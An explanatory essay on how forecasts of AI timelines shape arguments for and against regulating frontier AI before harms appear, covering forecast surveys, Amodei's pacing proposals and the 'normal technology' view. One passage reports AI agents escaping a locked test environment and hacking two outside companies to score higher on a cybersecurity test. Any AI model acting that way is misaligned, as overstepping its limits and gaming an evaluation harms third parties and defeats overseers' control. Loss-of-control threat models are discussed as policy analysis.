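# How beliefs about AI timelines shape positions on regulating AI in advance

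## What timelines and anticipatory regulation are, and where forecasts stand

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some high level of ability. Anticipatory regulation is binding oversight that a government adopts before anyone has demonstrated the harm it addresses. People who expect highly capable AI within a few years tend to want government oversight in place before any disaster, while people who expect it decades from now tend to call that oversight premature. Much of the argument takes place in the United States, where Congress and state legislatures spent 2025 and 2026 disputing what rules, if any, should bind the companies that train the most capable models.

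The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, holds a strong form of the first position. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company would likely arrive during 2027. They concluded that the industry urgently needs to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold nearly the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that drastic policies built for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The two groups have since found enough common ground to write an essay together. They still disagree about dates, but by less than it first appears, because their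 forecasts are partly about different events.

### Timelines as probability distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution over when a defined kind of AI will first exist, with some chance by 2028, a larger chance by 2030, and so on. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think that AI is as likely as not to exist. A timeline is short if its median is within about five years and long if its median is fifteen or more years away.

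A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord from earlier in 2026, illustrates this with the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held at the time. Kokotajlo was estimating when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030. The single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, with 10% of the probability on either side. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Someone who hears "four years" will probably imagine three to five, a far narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

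Most published timelines have this lopsided shape, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail, so the most likely year falls before the median. This difference caused public confusion over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which told a detailed story of AI overtaking humans during 2027. Many readers took the title for a prediction. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later.

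Ord suspects that people disagree about timelines partly because they emphasize different parts of the same probability distribution. Those who worry about catastrophe stress that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter enormously if true. More cautious commentators point out that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

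### Different events under one name

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition, and forecasters often use the term for different events. The least demanding common definition is an AI that can do the mental work most people can do. Advanced AI is a higher standard, requiring an AI to match or exceed top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence goes well beyond any human. Some forecasters focus instead on when AI will automate AI research, because they expect AI that improves AI to bring the other milestones soon afterwards.

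The AI Futures Project splits this last path into steps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is roughly the same as advanced AI.

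The wording of a question can shift forecasts of AI timelines by decades, even among similar respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation would seem to consist of tasks.

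Two people can agree on when AI will reach a given capability and still differ by decades on when its economic and social effects will follow. Suppose both expect advanced AI in 2030. One thinks that such systems will quickly take over their own deployment, design the products and run the firms, so that the economy looks different by 2033. The other expects comparable change around 2055, because hospitals, courts and factories will have to rebuild their procedures around AI one at a time, under liability rules and with staff who must learn to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor take the second view. They cite electric power, which greatly raised factory output only after owners had redesigned buildings and work around it, decades after the technology became available. Recent experience gives this view some support. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) conceded that not much about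 the world changed when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to seem human.

The date that matters to a lawmaker depends on the harm. Mass unemployment requires employers to adopt AI widely, so slow adoption would delay it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. This could begin inside one company's data centre before the system is on sale, so slow adoption in hospitals, for example, would not delay it.

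### Anticipatory regulation and the Collingridge dilemma

Most safety law is reactive. Legislatures act after a harm has occurred and the public has demanded a response. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Anticipatory regulation would impose such duties before the first harm occurs. The two approaches can overlap, since Congress passed the 1938 act in response to one drug, but its safety requirement has applied to every new drug since, before any harm from that drug.

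Voluntary restraint does not count as regulation of either kind. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called both for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Only the mandatory rules would be anticipatory regulation. Such rules usually target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. US bills define these developers by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue. The level of government also matters in the United States, because Congress can override state rules, a power known as preemption, without necessarily replacing them with federal ones.

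David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what the harms will be. By the time the harms are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. A British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. It could hardly have foreseen suburbs, smog or a century of road deaths, and by the time people understood these effects, whole cities depended on driving.

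Timelines determine how long a government can study AI before it reaches Collingridge's second difficulty, when the technology is too entrenched to change easily. A government with decades can study the technology for years and still act in time, but one with only three years may not be able to, because oversight has a lead time, which is the time from the decision to regulate until the oversight works in practice. Legislators have to pass a law, an agency has to hire people who understand the models, and courts have to hear the challenges. If the lead time is longer than the warning, a government that waits for clear evidence will have its oversight ready only after the harm. However, a short timeline doesn't reduce the ignorance that Collingridge described. It makes delay riskier without making early rules any better, and bad rules can become as entrenched as bad technology.

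Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Economists would say that such decisions preserve option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Legislatures can do this in several ways. A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires the law to be re-examined on set dates but does not make it expire. A trigger is a measurable condition, such as a test result, that brings a legal duty into force or ends it. Lawmakers can also look for robust measures, which do acceptably well under every timeline they take seriously, even if they are not the best option for any single timeline.

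### Forecasts in late 2026

The most systematic recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier prediction questions. The survey set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would first exist.

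The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which puts the overall median after 2050. (The arithmetic is rough, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.) Experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still running, the evaluation nonprofit METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests that the panel was slow to absorb recent progress, though an error over eight months does not refute a forecast for 2050.

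Prominent individuals expect much earlier dates, often for easier events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Legg's newer figure is a 65 percent chance before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI in the stricter sense, with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026).

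The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, has changed his view less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

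| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AGI that most of the panel recognises | No comparable figure | Median 2050, if before 2100 (May 2026) |
| Superforecasters | The same | No comparable figure | Median 2047, if before 2100 (May 2026) |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 (December 2025) | 65% before 2028, provisional (November 2026) |
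| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Within five years (by April 2025) | Within two to three years (October 2026) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Earlier: AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does. Latest: AI that matches the best experts in every field | Median 2032 (2025) | By 2030 (November 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | Earlier: full automation of remote work. Latest: full automation | Median 2045 (2025) | Median 2040 (November 2026) |
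| AI 2027 authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely during 2027 (November 2026) |
| AI 2027 authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Kokotajlo: median 2030 (early 2026) | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that since August the AI 2027 team has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The expert panel's question did not include this assumption, so some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 may reflect panelists who expect regulation, war or a financial crash to slow development. The assumption also means that a delay caused by a new law would not refute the AI 2027 team's forecasts.

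Forecasts have shortened considerably over a longer period. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, starting around 2020, according to a chart reproduced in the Forethought essay. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median for transformative AI at roughly 2050, and two years later at roughly 2040. The policy researcher Helen Toner has observed that even "long" timelines are now short by the standards of a decade ago. However, individual forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's lengthened after *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because a forecast can shift by more than a year in a single quarter, legislators have reason to be cautious about writing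 any one forecaster's date into a statute.

### Evidence on the pace of progress

Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, updated their views in November because of a measurement by METR. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

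From there they extrapolated in several ways. Continuing the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid 2028. These dates are fairly close, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

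OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that the AI agents used by the company's researchers completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that researchers had also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better. Performance varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained that the agents had poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's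 coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By November 30, however, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* had reported that the company attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, and that agents already controlled part of the computing resources for the next models. Both accounts could be true, since agents may do useful work without yet shortening the whole process. But a company has different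 reasons for emphasis in a safety report and a publicity interview, and neither source settles whether AI is speeding up its own development.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these same company data to criticize the fast forecasts. It compares the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google to the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times too long. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Unlike real research, benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with checkable answers, which is also why METR's figure may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

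Naam has the stronger argument about how much AI can do unaided today, but that doesn't show that progress is slow. A success rate that goes from 13% to 35% in seven months is low but rising fast, and forecasters have to decide whether it will keep rising or stall on the messier tasks that remain. Past forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%, and by August their group's range was 70–90%. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that a new model had reached about 12 hours and that the forecast already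 felt much too conservative, although the uncertainty on that measurement ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Planning over the whole range

Ord sees this evidence as a reason to stop trying to choose a single forecast. Informed people disagree too widely for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them hold wide distributions themselves. The Forethought essay warns governments against two mistakes that are easy to make after accepting this uncertainty. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not plan as though it won't, merely because experts also find that outcome credible. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord thinks it will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude responses remain.

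Ord recommends that governments hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone warrants, because they would be least prepared for it. They also need plans for late arrival. By 2035 the leading companies, technical methods and balance of power over chips may all be different, and the public may be far angrier about jobs, so a measure fitted closely to the industry of 2026 could be useless by the time it matters.

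The argument depends on treating the rival forecasters as roughly equal in judgment, and someone who finds METR's November evidence decisive will not want to average it with a survey from May. Yet even the AI 2027 forecasts, after their most dramatic revision, leave between 35% and 65% of the probability on 2028 or later for AI that outperforms top experts. A wide distribution rules out planning for a single date, including a distant one, but it doesn't determine how much a legislature should spend on the early years or which rules it should write.

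## The case for oversight now because time is short

Supporters of regulating AI early compare how long it will be until AI becomes dangerous with how long it takes to build effective oversight. They differ over details, but most reason in four steps.

1. Advanced AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Oversight takes years to build.
3. Some of the harms that such AI could cause, such as loss of control, would be permanent.
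4. So governments must start building oversight before anyone has demonstrated those harms.

The first premise is only that advanced AI may arrive soon, so people can accept it without having short timelines. Someone whose median estimate is 2045 might still see a 10% chance that it arrives within five years, and might think that is enough to justify preparing.

The argument depends most on its third premise, that some of the harm could be permanent. If advanced AI arrived in 2028 and Congress needed until 2032 to get a regulator working, but society could recover from anything that went wrong in between, Congress could wait for the first disaster and legislate afterwards, as it did with drugs in 1938. People would suffer from the delay, but lawmakers would get a second chance, which they would not have if an AI system escaped human control for good. The dates matter because they determine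 how soon the work has to start. A permanent harm forty years away would still call for oversight in advance, but the work would not necessarily have to start this year.

The third premise also has the least direct evidence, since nobody has seen an AI system escape control permanently. It depends on a further assumption, that smaller accidents won't give governments enough warning. If AI systems caused several containable accidents over ten years before they could cause an uncontainable one, lawmakers could respond to the early ones in time to prevent it. Fast progress makes this less likely because it shortens the time between the first accidents and the worst one.

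### The EU AI Act as a measure of lead time

The European Union's AI Act shows how long oversight can take. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). If the new dates hold, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

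If Congress took up a comparable bill in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the law would enter into force in spring 2030 and its main duties would begin between mid-2033 and spring 2034. The AI 2027 team expects AI to outperform the best human experts well before then. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts AGI around 2050 or later, which would leave more than a decade to spare.

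The example somewhat exaggerates the delay for rules on frontier models. The 2021 proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, and European lawmakers settled on duties for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, less than three years later. Postponing the high-risk duties was also partly a political choice. But one official reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, so passing the statute had not been enough to establish working oversight.

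American proposals have a similar gap. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. It found that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of state law far more fully than the definitions of the thresholds, the methods for measuring models or the institutions that would assess them. Most of what the system needed to function did not yet exist, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

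### The AI 2027 team and the employees' letter

The AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project published its own policy plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The team writes that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within 1 to 10 years, and describes two ways this could go permanently wrong. Humans could lose control of the systems. Or the companies could keep control, and a tiny group, possibly one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. The second danger doesn't require any AI to misbehave, so someone who finds loss of control far-fetched could still accept that some harms would be permanent.

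*AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that decision, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who call the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. They want something like it soon because they are unsure how much time remains. Their reason for urgency is that AI could arrive at the early end of a wide range of dates, and that reason would still hold if it took the full ten years.

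Employees of the AI companies asked for much less in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

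As Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed it and said that it was unclear whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Asking for preparation requires weaker premises than asking for a slowdown, because a signer only has to believe that the tools take time to build and that the world might need them.

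More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed the letter a day after it was published (Nolan, 2026), and the count was 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many senior people inside rival companies take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what the 90% or more of their colleagues who hadn't signed think.

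Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. Soares argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about its safety. Soares also asked how oversight would solve the problem of self-improving machines. Early oversight is worth having only if it works, which the four steps don't address. A government could build an agency in time and still find that its inspectors couldn't tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

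### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because AI was advancing too fast for it. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

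The September essay gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with no worse motives but greater capabilities, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That disaster wouldn't clearly be permanent, and on its own it supports acting quickly more than it supports the third premise. The case for permanent harm rests on Amodei's further claim that the scale of damage would keep increasing as AI grew more powerful.

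Amodei also thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have revealed little about alignment risks. Today's models do misbehave in informative ways, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument doesn't apply to building a regulator, since a government could have hired staff and written standards in 2023 however weak the models were.

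On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
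- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to build later ones.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Several of these rules would apply before a company sells anything, which matters because loss of control could begin that early.

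Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei answers the objection that even a slower pace would let China catch up by arguing that the United States should combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres and stronger security against theft. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to copy or steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models.

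### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that a big lab can absorb the plan's fixed costs because it sells a single family of models, but that such costs don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

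Sacks has a more specific complaint about who would count as a frontier developer. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., October 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

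The framework Anthropic published in June partly answers this. Quartz (2026) reported that its rules would apply only to a developer that passes the computing threshold and either earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both financial limits would be exempt however large its model. This reply works against Sacks only if the bill in Congress keeps those limits. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities, because the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

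VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. The two replies are in tension. If small models are dangerous enough to regulate, some of the cost will fall on small companies, as Sacks predicts. A law that exempts small companies will miss some of the models that worry safety advocates.

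A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be necessary. Anthropic's commercial interest gives lawmakers good reason to distrust its choice of thresholds, but it doesn't show that advanced AI is far away or that its harms could be repaired. Sacks does dispute the danger itself. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval regime. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the threat of paying can make companies more careful. This works well for harms that money can repair and the company can afford, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no functioning court to sue in. The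 choice between liability and advance approval therefore depends largely on the third premise.

Dave Karpf shares the suspicion of Anthropic's motives but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators invited in by a company lack that backing. Amodei concedes much of this in his November essay, writing that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution because a single company that defects could put the public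 at risk.

### Fast and slow instruments

People with short timelines tend to favour measures that can start quickly, even crude ones, over institutions that would take years to build. For example, a post on the online forum LessWrong, written soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, compared the best strategies for AGI arriving before 2030 and for AGI arriving later. For the early case, the post recommended working directly with the few companies likely to build AGI, because advocacy takes years to change national policy. It gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030. For the later case, it recommended more work with governments and more training of new researchers, who might not contribute for many years.

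The post therefore drew a conclusion quite different from the one that people with short timelines usually draw today. It implied that if AGI was coming soon, people should spend less effort on legislation because laws would come too late. This is a weakness in the four-step argument. The longer oversight takes to build, the stronger the reason to start early, but only if there is still time to finish. A law on the EU's schedule would do nothing about advanced AI that arrives in 2028. The argument for slow institutions is strongest if advanced AI is perhaps five to ten years away, and anyone who expects it in two years needs a form of oversight that can be built faster.

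Commenters on the post objected that companies rarely accept costly restraints just because they are asked to, and usually need a state to require them. That objection has held up well. One commenter also pointed out that governments can change course rapidly if AI systems suddenly become more capable or cause an incident. An incident came in 2026, and the first responses were fast and voluntary. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. That is a very short time for Congress, particularly around an election, so it is little evidence of how long a statute would take. It does show that companies can make commitments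 well before any law requires them.

Executive action is a middle option between a company's promise and a statute. In June, Amodei wanted the government to extend President Trump's executive order on AI to require testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before the model can do research aimed at improving later ones, and has delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait more than four times as long as the 14 days. A company that waits longer than its competitors falls behind them, which is the usual argument for a rule that binds everyone.

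The AI 2027 team has gone furthest in arranging measures by speed. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow frontier development today with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. They describe four options:

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, for example by spending all their computing power on running existing ones | A stopgap until rules exist that let training resume |
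| Computing quotas | At least 70%, say, goes to serving outside users and 25% to safety work that companies must publish | Auditors need extensive access inside companies |
| Limit on AI that does AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise when AI is doing AI research |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate the danger, and the government sets a maximum | Needs more preparation and depends on subjective judgments |

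Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option and work towards the last, choosing only one of the two in the middle. They might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. The last option is their ideal because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods even when those methods are less efficient. But it is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government, since an official can distort a judgment about risk more easily than a count of computing power. They wrote the proposals in less than a week, call them tentative, and hoped to have a more thoroughly tested plan within a few months.

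## The case that early oversight is premature

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments don't need drastic powers over AI in advance. They think society already slows AI down, as supporters of early oversight want governments to do. Because AI will take decades to spread through the economy, they argue, people will have time to notice problems and correct them along the way.

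### Why the effects could be slow

The argument divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on the paper give an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the product, for example to make simple apps. Eventually people and organisations change how they live and work, so that software designed for a single person, for example, becomes common. A breakthrough can greatly speed up the first stage without shortening the last, which depends on training, contracts, laws and habits.

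Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because institutions can't easily foresee how a more complex model will fail. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that a doctor had already spotted.

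AI also has to learn from the real world, which takes longer than learning from a simulation. The program AlphaZero mastered its games in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars drive in harder conditions and collect data for still better cars. But a crash can kill someone, so companies had to expand testing cautiously, and the process took more than two decades. Office work has a milder version of this problem. Much of what employees know isn't written down, so developers may have to learn it one industry, or even one firm, at a time.

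High benchmark scores don't remove these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge. A lawyer preparing a court filing also has to choose a strategy, which has no answer key. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to grade, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession. They criticize forecasts on the same grounds. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science.

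Early figures also seemed to show less use of AI than headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

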